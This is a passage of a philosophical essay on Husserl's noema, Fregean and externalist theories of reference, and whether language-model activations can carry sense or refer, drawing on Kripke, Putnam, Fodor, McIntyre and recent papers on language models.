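In defence, Drummond argues that the noema is the tree considered in abstraction from its real existence, and that the reflecting person has set aside facts about its chemistry. The example of Anna supports this only up to a point. She earns a salary as mayor and nothing as a mother, and no one infers that there are two women. But a journalist who leaves out Anna's health doesn't say that she can't fall ill. Husserl does more than leave out combustion. He says that the sense *cannot* burn and *has no* chemical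 elements, which is false of the tree however one considers it. The Fregean reading fits this passage better, and Drummond's formula "neither distinct nor simply identical" describes the difficulty more than it resolves it.

Husserl also writes that each noema has a sense and relates through it to "its" object, which sounds as if the sense points to something else. Drummond answers this with §101, which discusses experiences in several layers. If someone remembers looking at a painting of the garden, their attention can pass through the memory and the painting to the garden itself. Husserl says that attention passes "straight through the noemata" until it reaches an object beyond which it cannot go. Drummond therefore takes this relation to run from the whole noema to its innermost part, the determinable X. This requires reading "its object" as something already inside the noema, which is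 strained.

Zahavi counters with an unpublished manuscript, probably from 1922, in which Husserl calls it false to say that consciousness relates to a transcendent object (one outside consciousness) through its immanent noematic sense. Husserl adds, "I have never meant something like this," and says he would be surprised to find that wording in *Ideas*. Føllesdal had said that he knew of no passage in Husserl's papers that contradicted his interpretation, and this one certainly appears to. But in §129 of *Ideas I*, which Føllesdal cites for his third thesis, Husserl writes that consciousness relates to its object "in and through" the sense, which is close to the wording he later disowned. The manuscript is therefore good evidence of what Husserl wanted to hold in 1922, but weaker evidence of what he had committed himself to nine years earlier.

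Willard agrees that the noema differs from the object but denies that it is a Fregean sense. A sheet of white paper looks grey at dusk. The person sees white paper, and would be mistaken if they saw grey paper, so the grey look is not a property of what they see. It isn't part of the mental act either. Willard takes the noema to be this look, an appearance that exists only while the act lasts. It therefore can't be Føllesdal's abstract entity, which has no position in time. It can't be the object either, because something can appear to a person in a certain way when it isn't that way or doesn't exist. Willard admits to having said mostly what the noema is not, and ends by wondering whether a sufficiently detailed account of the acts could do without noemata.

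### Is the noema inside the mind?

The two readings disagree about whether internalism or externalism holds for noemata, which matters for any system whose inner workings can be inspected. Internalism is the view that what a thought is about depends only on what goes on inside the thinker. Externalism is the view that it also depends on the thinker's surroundings. If internalism holds for noemata, one could in principle specify a noema by examining the thinker in enough detail.

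The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus regarded Husserl as a typical internalist. He accepted Føllesdal's reading and took the reduction to be a way of ignoring the world to study our mental representations of it, which work the same way whatever the world is like. He thought no account of such representations could explain how people deal with actual things, so philosophers should turn from Husserl to Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who began from people already at work in the world. McIntyre reached a similar verdict from the problem of "this". He argued that if what a perception is about depends on the occasion, a method that sets the occasion aside can't capture it.

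Zahavi thinks Dreyfus is right about Husserl as Føllesdal reads him, but wrong about Husserl himself. If the noema is the object as it is meant, then it is a thing in the world and can't work "regardless of how the world is". Dreyfus also seems to have the chronology backwards. The *Logical Investigations*, written before Husserl introduced the reduction, declared the object's existence irrelevant, while later texts say that phenomenology eventually brings back everything it had bracketed. The main evidence for Dreyfus's reading is §49 of *Ideas I*, where Husserl says that annihilating the world would modify consciousness but not affect its existence. Zahavi replies that the section's meaning is disputed and that Husserl later criticised this approach because it invited people to think of the subject as cut off from the world. This reply helps defend the later Husserl, but Dreyfus still has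 a case about *Ideas I*, the book that introduced the noema.

Hallucination is the Fregeans' best argument here, since they can say that someone who hallucinates a pink elephant has the same noema as someone who sees one, but no object. Nikolić replies that for Husserl every act has an object. Someone who imagines a centaur has as their object a centaur that they posit in imagining it. This comes uncomfortably close to Brentano's inner objects. Zahavi avoids this by saying that the hallucinated elephant doesn't exist anywhere, inside the mind or outside it.

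Zahavi instead questions the inference from hallucination to a shared noema. It resembles a familiar argument for internalism, that a perception and a perfect hallucination must have a common core because a person can't tell them apart. Many externalists reject that argument. Zahavi also doubts that the two are indistinguishable once we look beyond a single moment, since later experience fails to confirm the hallucinated elephant and nobody else can see it. This is a reasonable account of how people find out that they were hallucinating, but it explains little about what they were aware of before they found out. Zahavi grants that Drummond's side needs to give a fuller account. He also concedes that the reply wouldn't work for someone whose whole life was a hallucination, a scenario he expects phenomenologists to reject.

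Zahavi concludes that Husserl belongs in neither camp. Husserl would reject any externalism that reduces being about something to a causal correlation with it, but could accept one on which meaning still determines the object and itself involves the world. Fregeans could accept this second kind too, by keeping the sense as an intermediary and letting its identity depend on the surroundings, as the particular meaning of "this" does. So a Fregean can deny that a noema can be identified from the inside of a system alone, and someone who follows Sokolowski and Drummond must deny it, because on their reading the object is part of what the noema is.

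### What an investigator could still study

On the object reading, a researcher who finds an activation in a language model that responds to "the evening star" has no reason to look for a sense that connects it to Venus, because there is no such item, either in the vector or as something abstract that the vector expresses. If the activation is about anything, the researcher has to describe what it is about by describing Venus as it figures for the model. A complete list of the activations would not provide that description. Given what Husserl would say about causal correlation, a strong correlation between an activation and sentences about Venus would not provide it either.

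A researcher could still tell the model that, in a story, a spacecraft has landed on the evening star, and then ask whether anything has landed on the morning star. If the model carries the landing over, and does the same with other facts and other wordings, then it treats both as names for one planet. The researcher could also test what the model expects of Venus beyond what the prompts mention, and whether it revises those expectations about the same planet when a prompt contradicts them. These tests correspond to walking around the tree. Probes and patching are still useful because they show which parts of the computation make this behaviour possible. But instead of reporting that "this vector has the sense *evening star*", the researcher would write that "with this vector in place, the model treats Venus as something one sees after sunset".

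The comparison between state and output changes in the same way. For Smith and McIntyre, a remark about the tree can have the same sense as a glance at it. Nikolić, following Drummond, thinks our ability to put an experience into words shows only that we can speak about the object we had already seen. A model's internal state and its printed sentence would then be about the same planet, and an investigator would ask whether the planet appears in the same way in both. It might not, since later computation could still treat the planet as Venus after the model has printed "Mars", and the investigator could discover this without assigning a sense to any vector. All of this assumes that objects can appear to a language model at all, as they do to a person in a garden.

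The case with no object is again awkward. Suppose a model names a novel nobody has written and describes its plot consistently over several pages. A Fregean can say that the model's state has a sense, if it has one at all, but no referent. Sokolowski and Drummond have no novel to describe as it figures for the model. Zahavi's remedy for the pink elephant was to wait for further experience and to ask other people. A model that can search a library catalogue could do something similar, but one that only continues the text could be corrected only by what it had already written.

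## The view that reference is fixed from outside the model

On both readings of the noema, what a thought is about depends on how the thinker means it. Externalists about names say that a name's reference depends instead on where the name came from and the community that uses it. A speaker can therefore refer to a person without being able to single that person out. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued for this view in the 1970s, and several philosophers have since applied it to language models. If they are right, a researcher could know every number inside a model and still not know whom its words refer to.

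### Referring without knowing

Kripke argued against the theory that each speaker associates a name with a description, and that the name refers to whatever fits the description. The description plays the role of Frege's sense, although scholars dispute whether Frege himself held this theory. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the problem with a student named Luke. He has read only one sentence about Peano, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, but Luke repeats the claim about Peano in a text to a friend. On the description theory, Luke's "Peano" refers to whoever proved the result, so it refers to Gödel and the text should be true. But the text is a false claim about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano.

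Luke may also believe that the man's contemporaries called him "Peano", which might seem to pick out the right person. Mandelkern and Linzen reply with a case adapted from Kripke. Suppose both men went by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes, and only later writers gave them the names we know. Luke's extra belief would then also be false, but he would still be referring to Peano.

Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* divides Kripke's account into how a name's reference is fixed and how it is transmitted. Parents fix the reference when they name their baby, and other people then learn the name and pass it on. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to Richard Feynman even if they know only that he is a famous physicist and cannot tell him from Murray Gell-Mann. Kripke added that people who learn a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone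 who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition and starts a new chain.

Putnam made a similar argument about words such as "water". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water" but referred to different liquids. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, because the speaker's word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

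### From Luke to a language model

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. Koch recounts their example of a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. However well it imitates their use of "coconut", it has never been on land and can't connect the word to anything there.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that if referring to something required contact with it or knowledge about it, Luke could not refer to Peano either. A model receives only strings of symbols, but people produced those strings while talking about things, and the strings have that history whether or not the model can access it. Ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out Luke's sentence have said nothing, because no chain connects their trail to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think a chain of the right kind may connect a model's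 "Peano" to the man himself, since models use language in apparently ordinary ways and so seem to belong to our speech community, but they do not consider this decisive.

They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen on which he reads text and sends messages, and he gradually becomes fluent. Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is human and presumably has beliefs and intentions, and Kripke's condition requires an intention.

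Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish two intentions that reference might require. The first is the intention to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, and Luke's case shows that reference doesn't require it. The second is an implicit intention to use a word as one's community does, which we readily attribute to a small child who couldn't explain what a community is. They leave open whether a model can have the second intention.

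Koch argues that a model can use a name to refer without intending to use it as earlier speakers did. He assumes that models have no mental states at all, and he separates learning a name from using it later. People use names more or less automatically, so later use requires only that they don't intend to depart from earlier usage, and a model without intentions trivially meets this requirement. When someone first learns a name, something must make their future use continuous with the use they learned it from. Koch says that a model's training does what an intention does in people, because it shapes the model to use words as its texts use them. Kripke's condition was meant to rule out cases like someone hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark, and a model trained in this way will not arbitrarily give a name a new referent.

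Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects to Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. People use words to describe a beach ball in front of them, or to apologise, and a text-only model does neither. But Koch does not need such a strong claim, because a name keeps its reference through many differences in use. For example, someone who never apologises can still refer to Peano.

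*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, raises a more serious difficulty. It argues that a model's training uses texts only as data about which words follow which. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books also uses the books as data, and what Kant meant doesn't affect the count. Training preserves the pattern of words around "Peano", but it is not obvious that this also preserves the name's reference.

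### Two models with the same weights

The pattern and the reference can come apart completely. Suppose that Twin Earth also has a mathematician called Peano, who is a different man from ours. By an enormous coincidence, everything people there have written matches everything people here have written, letter for letter. A laboratory on each planet trains a model on its planet's texts, in the same order and from the same random starting values. Training is a calculation:

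$$W = T(D, r)$$

Here $D$ is the training text as a string of tokens, $r$ is the training settings and random starting values, and $W$ is the resulting weights. Neither Peano is among the inputs. Since $D$ and $r$ are the same on both planets, so is $W$. If both models receive the prompt "Who proved that arithmetic is incomplete?", their activations match at every layer, and with the same sampling they print the same answer.

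Suppose a model on Earth and its counterpart on Twin Earth both answer "Peano". On Kripke's account, the name refers to our Peano when the Earth model prints it and to the Twin Earth Peano when the other model does. If the Twin Earth Peano proved the result and ours did not, the answer is true only on Twin Earth, even though the two models are internally identical.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine a similar case, in which a community speaks English\*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. They say a model trained on English\* texts would plausibly learn exactly the same weights as one trained on English, and conclude that training isn't sensitive to what makes text intelligible. An externalist can accept this, because Luke isn't sensitive to the difference either. If the sentence he read had been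 about the Twin Earth Peano, he would have sent his friend the same text, but it would have been about someone else.

The example threatens Frege's principle that sense determines reference, once someone applies it to the inside of a model. Let $h$ be the activation at "Peano" and $s$ its sense. The following claims cannot all be true:

- The sense depends only on the activation: $s = \sigma(h)$.
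- The sense determines the referent: $\text{referent} = g(s)$.
- The activation on Earth is about our Peano, and the activation on Twin Earth is about theirs.

Because the activations are equal, they have the same sense according to the first claim and the same referent according to the second, which contradicts the third. The example of the Tweedle twins raises the same problem for Smith and McIntyre's account of the noema. Denying that the activations are about anyone avoids the contradiction, but it leaves no inner reference for a sense to determine.

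A Fregean who accepts the third claim can give up the first and let senses depend on the world. The two activations would then have different senses because they have different histories, and sense would still determine reference. But no examination of a model could reveal which sense its activations have. The difference in sense would also explain nothing about what the models do. Frege introduced senses to explain how an identity statement can be informative, but the two models respond identically to every sentence, so no statement could be informative to one and not to the other.

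The Fregean can instead give up the second claim and make the inner sense only part of what determines the referent:

$$\text{referent} = g(s, k)$$

Here $k$ is the history behind the word. Both models might present Peano as the author of a set of axioms for arithmetic, and the history would determine which man the name referred to. Gareth Evans developed a theory of roughly this kind for human speakers. As Koch explains it, a name refers to the main causal source of the information that a speaker associates with it, even if most of that information is false. The referent therefore depends partly on what is inside the speaker. Koch notes that Evans had beliefs in mind, so anyone who applies the theory to models must find something in them that plays the role of beliefs.

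Some defenders of the description theory include a name's history in the description. Luke's description might be "the man called 'Peano' in the text I learned the name from". Both models could have the corresponding sense, but "I" would stand for a different model on each planet. The referent would again depend on something besides the sense, so this is a version of the same reply.

Anyone who studies models does better to give up the second claim, because that leaves an inner sense that experiments could investigate. The two planets differ in $k$, but a researcher normally works with one model, whose training history doesn't change during the experiment. If $k$ stays fixed, two states with the same sense must have the same referent. So if a state and the printed word are about different things, they must also differ in sense.

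This holds only if each name has a single history, and names often have several. Green considers a model whose training texts use "Aristotle" both for the philosopher and for the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. He says that the name is then ambiguous, as it is in English, and that the surrounding text will often settle which man it refers to. The model's activations may also differ between the two uses. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a finding by Andy Coenen and colleagues that in BERT, an earlier language model, the vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by meaning. The model's inner state could therefore help select which chain a particular "Aristotle" belongs to, and that chain would fix which man the name refers to.

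### Five positions on models' words

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five positions. He distinguishes inferential semantics, the relations between expressions, from referential semantics, the relations between expressions and the world. Knowing that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, for example, is grasping an inferential relation.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
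|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Internal structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's concepts form a structure like that of the things they stand for |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because people's use of the words connects them to things |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on feedback from people |

Søgaard assigns Mandelkern and Linzen, and Koch, to the communicative-chains position. He holds a sixth position, which combines communicative chains with internal structure. He suggests that chains more naturally explain proper names, and internal structure concepts such as colours.

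Hattangadi and Schoubye are closest to the syntax-only position. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions, and that models can't have them. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, and they naturally take her to mean the baseball bat. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" meant, even when her audience has good reason to interpret it differently.

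They also think that externalists need intentions, since Kripke required one. The intention can be implicit. On their account, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the piece of equipment, and her intention consists in the role the animal concept plays in explaining what she says. Models have nothing similar, they argue, because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. But this is true only of the starting vector. Later layers of a transformer add information from the surrounding words, which produces the clusters in BERT. Their other argument, which doesn't depend on this mistake, is that the same architecture can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for words, let alone for bats. Answering it requires explaining what makes an internal state represent a thing.

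Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning although the photocopier intends nothing. They say the photocopier preserves what Carson wrote, whereas a model produces new text. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that a model's *sentences* inherit their meaning. It has less force against Koch's claim about names, since people also use inherited names in new sentences.

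If a model's outputs are meaningless, Hattangadi and Schoubye must explain why people learn from them. Their answer is that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text, and so give it an "ersatz meaning". Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out a problem with such views. If a model writes a biography of Peano in which "Peano" refers to nobody, its errors count as errors only under some reader's interpretation, and it becomes harder to hold the text to a public standard of truth.

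Baggio and Murphy nevertheless reject the externalist account, and Søgaard counts them among those who credit models with inference only. They argue that the account may cover names and words such as "water", but that no chain leads from "democracy" back to an object, and it is unclear which place a model's "here" could refer to. Following P. F. Strawson, they also say that only people refer, not words, and that people can do so only because they have minds that connect language with the world. They propose that a model's text can be *about* electrons in the sense that electrons are its subject matter, although neither the model nor its words refer to them. Readers could then check the text for truth, but this proposal doesn't settle which Peano the two planets' texts are about. To settle that, Baggio and Murphy would need either the history they hoped to do without or an interpreter on each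 planet.

Green agrees with Koch that models' words refer but thinks the causal theory is an unnecessarily controversial way to show it. He relies on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language, with some sensitivity to its grammar. A person who knows no Swahili can perform one by uttering "Mbwa anabweka", which means that the dog barks. The person has not said that the dog barks, because that would require knowing what the sentence means, but the words keep their Swahili meaning and the sentence can be true or false. If dust happened to settle in the same shapes, it would not form words. Models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their ordinary meanings. His argument also covers words such as "every" and "not", which no one ever introduced by pointing at something. But the grammar is the same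 on Earth and Twin Earth, so something else, presumably its history, must make a model's "Peano" a word of one community's language and not the other's. For names, then, Green's account still depends on facts outside the model.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because people designed it to give true and relevant answers, much as a thermostat can display the correct temperature. The essay compares ChatGPT to a bank's computer that sends a message "for SAMUEL" to an email account shared by a father and son who are both called Samuel. The name refers to only one of them, although no employee was thinking of either, because the system serves a purpose that the bank and its customers share. The essay also claims that if an exact duplicate of ChatGPT came into existence by accident, its sentences would not be true or false.

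Most externalists would accept the contrast with an accidental duplicate. The essay's evidence that models do not join Kripke's chains is weaker, because it relies partly on ChatGPT's own descriptions of how it works. Its positive proposal also leaves part of the question open. The designers on both planets share the general aim of building a system that answers truly, and this aim does not pick out either Peano. It may explain why the outputs count as statements, but the training texts still have to determine which Peano they are about.

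### Words, speakers and internal states

Søgaard thinks identical systems are a problem for the externalist. Some philosophers hold that only chatbots have referential semantics, because people's feedback connects them to the world. Søgaard imagines a model that already performs so well that training on this feedback changes none of its parameters. On their view, the chatbot would understand language and the original model would not, even though the two are identical. The same difference would hold between their copies on every website that shared them. Søgaard finds this absurd. He raises a similar case against those who appeal to chains in general. One company adjusts a copy of a model to be non-sexist, another adjusts a second copy to be socialist, and by chance the resulting models are identical. He asks whether the same output from the two would mean different things.

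This objection is more convincing against a claim about what a model understands than against a claim about what its words refer to. Two identical printed names can refer to different men, just as one of two physically identical banknotes can be a forgery because they came from different presses. The externalist also does not have to say that the two companies' models differ in what "Peano" refers to, since both models got the name from the same texts. It is much harder to believe that two identical systems differ in how well they *understand* a word. Søgaard also objects that a model might learn nothing from its training except that capital letters often follow full stops, and yet have the same causal connection to the texts as a good model. This too is a strong objection to the claim that a causal connection is enough for understanding, but a weaker one to a claim only about what the words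 refer to.

Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch and Green all argue only about the words a model outputs, and they explicitly set aside whether the model itself refers. In people, what a word refers to can differ from what the speaker refers to. In Green's example, a neighbour says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a wolfhound in the yard. The word "deerhound" refers to deerhounds, but the neighbour is referring to the wolfhound. Koch has some sympathy for the view that a model, if it refers at all, always refers to whatever its words refer to. On that view, a model could never print "Mars" and mean Venus, so we would learn nothing from treating it as a speaker that we couldn't learn from its words.

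Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, separates theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words do. He doubts that a model trained only to predict text meets the usual conditions for mental content, since it could learn to continue texts just as well in an artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing. But he thinks it is a mistake to infer that the model's outputs are meaningless, because words can get their meaning from an existing language. For the same reason, we can't infer mental content from meaningful outputs. A photocopied biography refers to Peano, although the photocopier has no thoughts about him. Likewise, if a model's printed "Peano" refers to Peano because of how people have used the name, that gives no reason to think that the activation behind it presents him in any way.

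The activation at "Peano" also has causes in texts about the man, so one could try to extend the causal chain into the model. But as Hattangadi and Schoubye remark, causal relations are everywhere, and most effects do not represent their causes. The claim that the two planets' activations are about different men therefore needs more support than Kripke's argument gives it, namely an account of what an activation must do, besides having the right causes, to be about a man.

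## Whether a state of a computer can have a noema

An activation can present Peano in a particular way only if it presents him at all. Philosophers argued about whether a computer's state could do this, in Husserl's sense, well before language models existed. In 1982 Dreyfus, who accepted Føllesdal's reading of the noema, proposed that Husserl had anticipated the theory of mind behind the artificial intelligence of the time. Dreyfus was a critic of that research, and he wanted to show that Husserl and the programmers had made the same mistake.

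### Dreyfus's comparison with Fodor

The theory came from the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* separated a representational theory of mind from a computational one. On the representational theory, a belief is a relation between a person and an inner symbol. Someone who believes that Marvin is melancholy has something like an inner sentence that represents Marvin as melancholy, and someone who believes he is happy has a different one. The computational theory adds an account of how a person gets from one belief to another. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, quotes Fodor's formality condition, which is that mental processes "have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of these symbols. A symbol's formal properties are its shape and the arrangement of its parts, not its meaning.

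A pocket calculator works this way. It turns the patterns for 2 and 3 into the pattern for 5 whether the user is counting sheep or euros. A transformer has no obvious inner sentences, but it also meets the condition, since its layers respond only to the numbers in the activations, and the planet Venus can affect the result only through those numbers.

According to Haaparanta (1994), in *Intentionality, intuition and the computational theory of mind*, Dreyfus found both of Fodor's theories in Husserl. He matched the representational theory to Husserl's early view, on which the act itself represents, and the computational theory to the view in *Ideas*, on which an act is about something only because it has a noema. On Dreyfus's account, the noema has to pick out an object outside the mind, describe it under some aspect, and add further descriptions that the same object could have. The determinable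 X, the predicates and the open-ended expectations seem well suited to these three functions.

Husserl also thought that rules govern these expectations. If someone sees a thing as a tree, their beliefs about trees limit what they can find next. The tree may turn out to be an oak or an elm, and its hidden side may be black or brown. This sounds like a computer's description of a typical tree, with slots for the missing details. Dreyfus pointed out that Marvin Minsky's "frames", a major advance in artificial intelligence, used ideas that Husserl had developed first. Dreyfus saw considerable evidence that Husserl thought of noemata as formal structures, but none that he thought the rules concerned meaning.

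### McIntyre on form and content

The best-known reply came from McIntyre, who defends the same Fregean reading. In *Husserl and the Representational Theory of Mind* (1986), he agrees that Husserl and Fodor have much in common. Both study the mind as if nothing outside it existed, an approach Putnam had called methodological solipsism, and both look for descriptions that don't depend on what a thinker is made of. In 1925 Husserl said that counting must have the same essential structure in people, angels, devils or gods, so he would have had no reason to exclude a machine merely because it is made of silicon.

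They disagree about what the inner items are supposed to explain. In McIntyre's example, a man looks under his bed, sees a coiled rope, screams "Snake!" and runs away. His experience was of a rope in the sense that a rope caused it, but it was of a snake in the sense that he took the rope to be a snake, and he isn't afraid of ropes. McIntyre calls the experience's link to the rope its intentional relation, and he calls its seeming to be of a snake its intentional character.

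Fodor proposed that a thought is about the baseball player Robin Roberts because of some causal connection with him. This is a theory of the relation between a thought and its object. Someone who studies the mind in isolation has to leave such connections out, so Fodor concluded that representation is not strictly a mental feature. His conclusion suited the comparison of minds with computers, which make no use of what their symbols stand for. Husserl, however, wanted to explain a thought's character of being directed at an object, which would be the same even if the object did not exist.

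A defender of computation could say that an inner symbol has the content *snake* because of its formal links to other symbols, such as those for venom and for running away. McIntyre knows of no passage in which Husserl accepts anything like this, and several passages count against it. Husserl argued that sensations have no meaning in themselves and that no combination of them could produce one. He placed phenomenology outside the formal sciences. He also defined the horizon of an experience as further experiences *of the same object*, which already describes them by their content. McIntyre draws a comparison with Fred Dretske's argument about arithmetic. Dretske argues that a person who adds moves the numerals around partly because of what they mean to her, while a system that makes the same moves with symbols that mean nothing to it only simulates adding.

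McIntyre argues persuasively that Husserl was not a formalist, but whether his argument shows anything about computers is less clear. The formality condition restricts what a process responds to, but a state could still have content that affects no step of the process. Fodor later stressed that the laws of psychology concern what mental states mean, and that only the mechanisms that implement those laws work by form. McIntyre's own account of content is also thin. He says on Husserl's behalf that meanings represent because that is their nature, which gives us no way to tell whether a new kind of system has meanings.

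In the *Logical Investigations*, Husserl describes a calculating machine whose figures obey physical laws and also agree with arithmetic, although the machine does not understand them. He allows that human thinking might run on a similar mechanism, provided that we could recognize by further thinking that its results were right. In *Cognitive Science, Phenomenology, and the Unity of Science*, Lopes (2024) develops such remarks into the view that a symbolic mechanism like Fodor's underlies all structured thought. This view would do little to support the claim that a language model's states can have a noema, because Lopes regards neural networks as machines for mere association.

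The evidence no longer supports such a sharp distinction. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes a transformer that learned to trace chains of assignments in simple programs, such as "a = b, b = 7", using a procedure that does not depend on the particular variables or values. Experimenters confirmed this by intervening on its activations. The transformer was trained only for that task, and philosophers still dispute whether such networks contain symbols in Fodor's sense.

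### Matching Husserl's terms to a model

If a model's states can have content, the parts of Husserl's account should have counterparts in the model. *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, an early attempt from 2023 to find them, pairs Husserl's acts with a model's concepts, his terms with signs, and objects with objects. But an act is an event, unlike a concept, so a better match starts from what happens when the model processes a text.

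| In Husserl | In a language model | Kind of match |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The activations at one position in one run | Natural, since both are events, but the boundaries of a single "act" are stipulated |
| Noematic sense | What those activations present, and as what | Stipulated, unless a theory of representation supports it |
| Thetic character | Whether the model treats the content as true, supposed or fictional | Stipulated, and available only for some attitudes |
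| Object | The thing in the world | Natural |
| Expressive act | The output | Natural as a production of words, stipulated as an expression of an inner sense |

An activation exists during one computation, as a glance exists for a moment, while the weights persist like an ability. But a glance at a tree is one experience, whereas nothing in a model's computation determines whether to count a single layer, a single position or the processing of a whole sentence as the act.

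Attitudes are harder to match. A text-only model has no counterpart to seeing, but it may respond differently to "Venus has a moon" and "Suppose that Venus has a moon", which have the same content but invite different attitudes. The obvious way to look for such a difference is to train a probe on true and false statements. Millière and Buckner report that when Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes of this kind on negations of the original statements, the probes did worse than chance. The probes had probably learned to detect a feature that only correlated with truth in the training examples, such as being a simple positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia. Their failure leaves open whether the model has an attitude of belief that a better method would find.

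In the last row, Husserl's expressive act gives a thought's own sense to the words. The words a model outputs need not carry such a sense. A sampling rule picks the word, so the same final activation can lead to "Venus" in one run and "Hesperus" in the next. On Grindrod's view, the printed word can also be meaningful without any mental content behind it. The output therefore expresses an inner sense only if the model's internal state has one and that sense helps explain which words were likely.

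### A vector is not a sense

Noemata, as Føllesdal describes them, have no position in space or time, whereas a vector is stored in a chip's memory for a fraction of a second. Calling the vector a noema therefore seems to be a category mistake, like calling the ink on this page the number seven.

The objection is right that the vector is not identical to a noema, but nobody has to claim that it is. McIntyre suggests an easy repair to Husserl's theory that would bring it closer to Fodor's, which is to assume that there are inner symbols and treat noematic senses as their meanings. On this proposal, the vector has a sense in the way a printed sentence does, and that sense can be shared by different vectors just as two copies of a book share a meaning though their ink is different.

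Husserl's regress argument against inner objects seems to apply to inner symbols too, since a sign works as a sign only when someone takes it to stand for something else. McIntyre points out that computation avoids the regress because its symbols have their effects without anyone reading them. The later layers of a transformer multiply and add the numbers in a vector, which requires no interpretation.

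But this solution leaves the vector's meaning unexplained. Readers give a printed sentence its meaning by convention, and no convention covers the directions in a model's activations. Endlessly many functions could assign a sense to every vector, so anyone who says this vector has the sense *evening star* needs a reason to prefer a function that gives it that sense. Sokolowski and Drummond, who don't posit such senses, would still need to explain what makes Venus an object for the model at all, which is no easier.

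### Keeping the structure without the consciousness

Husserl didn't think that acts get their senses by convention either. He thought an act has a sense because it is a consciousness *of* something. He was willing to consider other kinds of beings, such as angels and devils, but these were still subjects with experiences. If language models have no experiences, their states strictly speaking have no noemata.

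One reply is to keep the structure of the noema and drop the consciousness. A state would still have a content, an attitude toward that content and at most one object in a given context. Fodor's work is a precedent because, according to Closer To Truth, he thought cognitive scientists had done remarkably well by studying intentionality and leaving consciousness aside. But he admitted that he was worried by Colin McGinn's claim that the two can't be separated in perceptual sensations. This worry is less pressing for a model processing the words "the evening star" than for a person looking at a red tomato, but it remains because Husserl thought that the use of words ultimately depends on perception.

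The reply has two drawbacks. Husserl identified senses by reflecting on his own experience, but a researcher cannot reflect on a model's experience and has to infer the model's content from probes, interventions and behaviour. The researcher may therefore be wrong in ways that Husserl thought he could not be. Seeing the tree also gave Husserl a reason to believe that it was there, and a state without experience gives no such reason.

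Dropping consciousness from Husserl's account causes the most serious loss in the example of the snake under the bed. McIntyre could say that the man's experience had the character of being of a snake because that is how it seemed to him. Without how it seemed, we are left with his tendency to scream, run and expect the thing to move. A model can have similar tendencies, but explaining content by what a state leads to is very close to the account that McIntyre rejected on Husserl's behalf. Someone who drops consciousness can keep Husserl's distinctions, but needs another theory of what gives a state its content.

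*Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) offers another way to apply phenomenology to deep learning, without Fodor's inner symbols. It draws on Merleau-Ponty, who held that our relation to the world does not depend on symbol-like representations. If neural networks should be understood the same way, then asking which sense a vector has is a mistake.

### Meaning in the reader

Some phenomenologists look for the meaning of a model's text in the people who read it. Byrne's *The Phenomenology of ChatGPT* starts from manuscripts of 1913–14 in which Husserl says that words come with a demand to understand them. We learn to feel this demand when people speak to us, and we still feel it when we read and no speaker is present. Byrne adds that quick replies, as in text messaging, make the demand seem to come from a particular person. Readers of ChatGPT therefore experience its words as coming from someone,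 even though they know no one is there. Byrne compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after we have measured them.

Byrne's account is about readers, not activations. But if it is right, readers would have the impression that a model means something whatever was going on inside it, so that impression is very weak evidence that the model's states have content.

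Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, try to explain why the text a model produces makes sense. They gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about the pandemic, and its answer described feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. They argue that people describe such experiences in regular ways, and that speaking always partly involves rearranging familiar patterns, as in a collage. A model that has picked up these patterns can combine them in ways that make new sense to readers, without understanding any of it. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* makes a related distinction between context and co-text, its term for other pieces of text. For a person, the context of "the evening star" includes the sky, while a model computes only the phrase's numerical relations to co-text.

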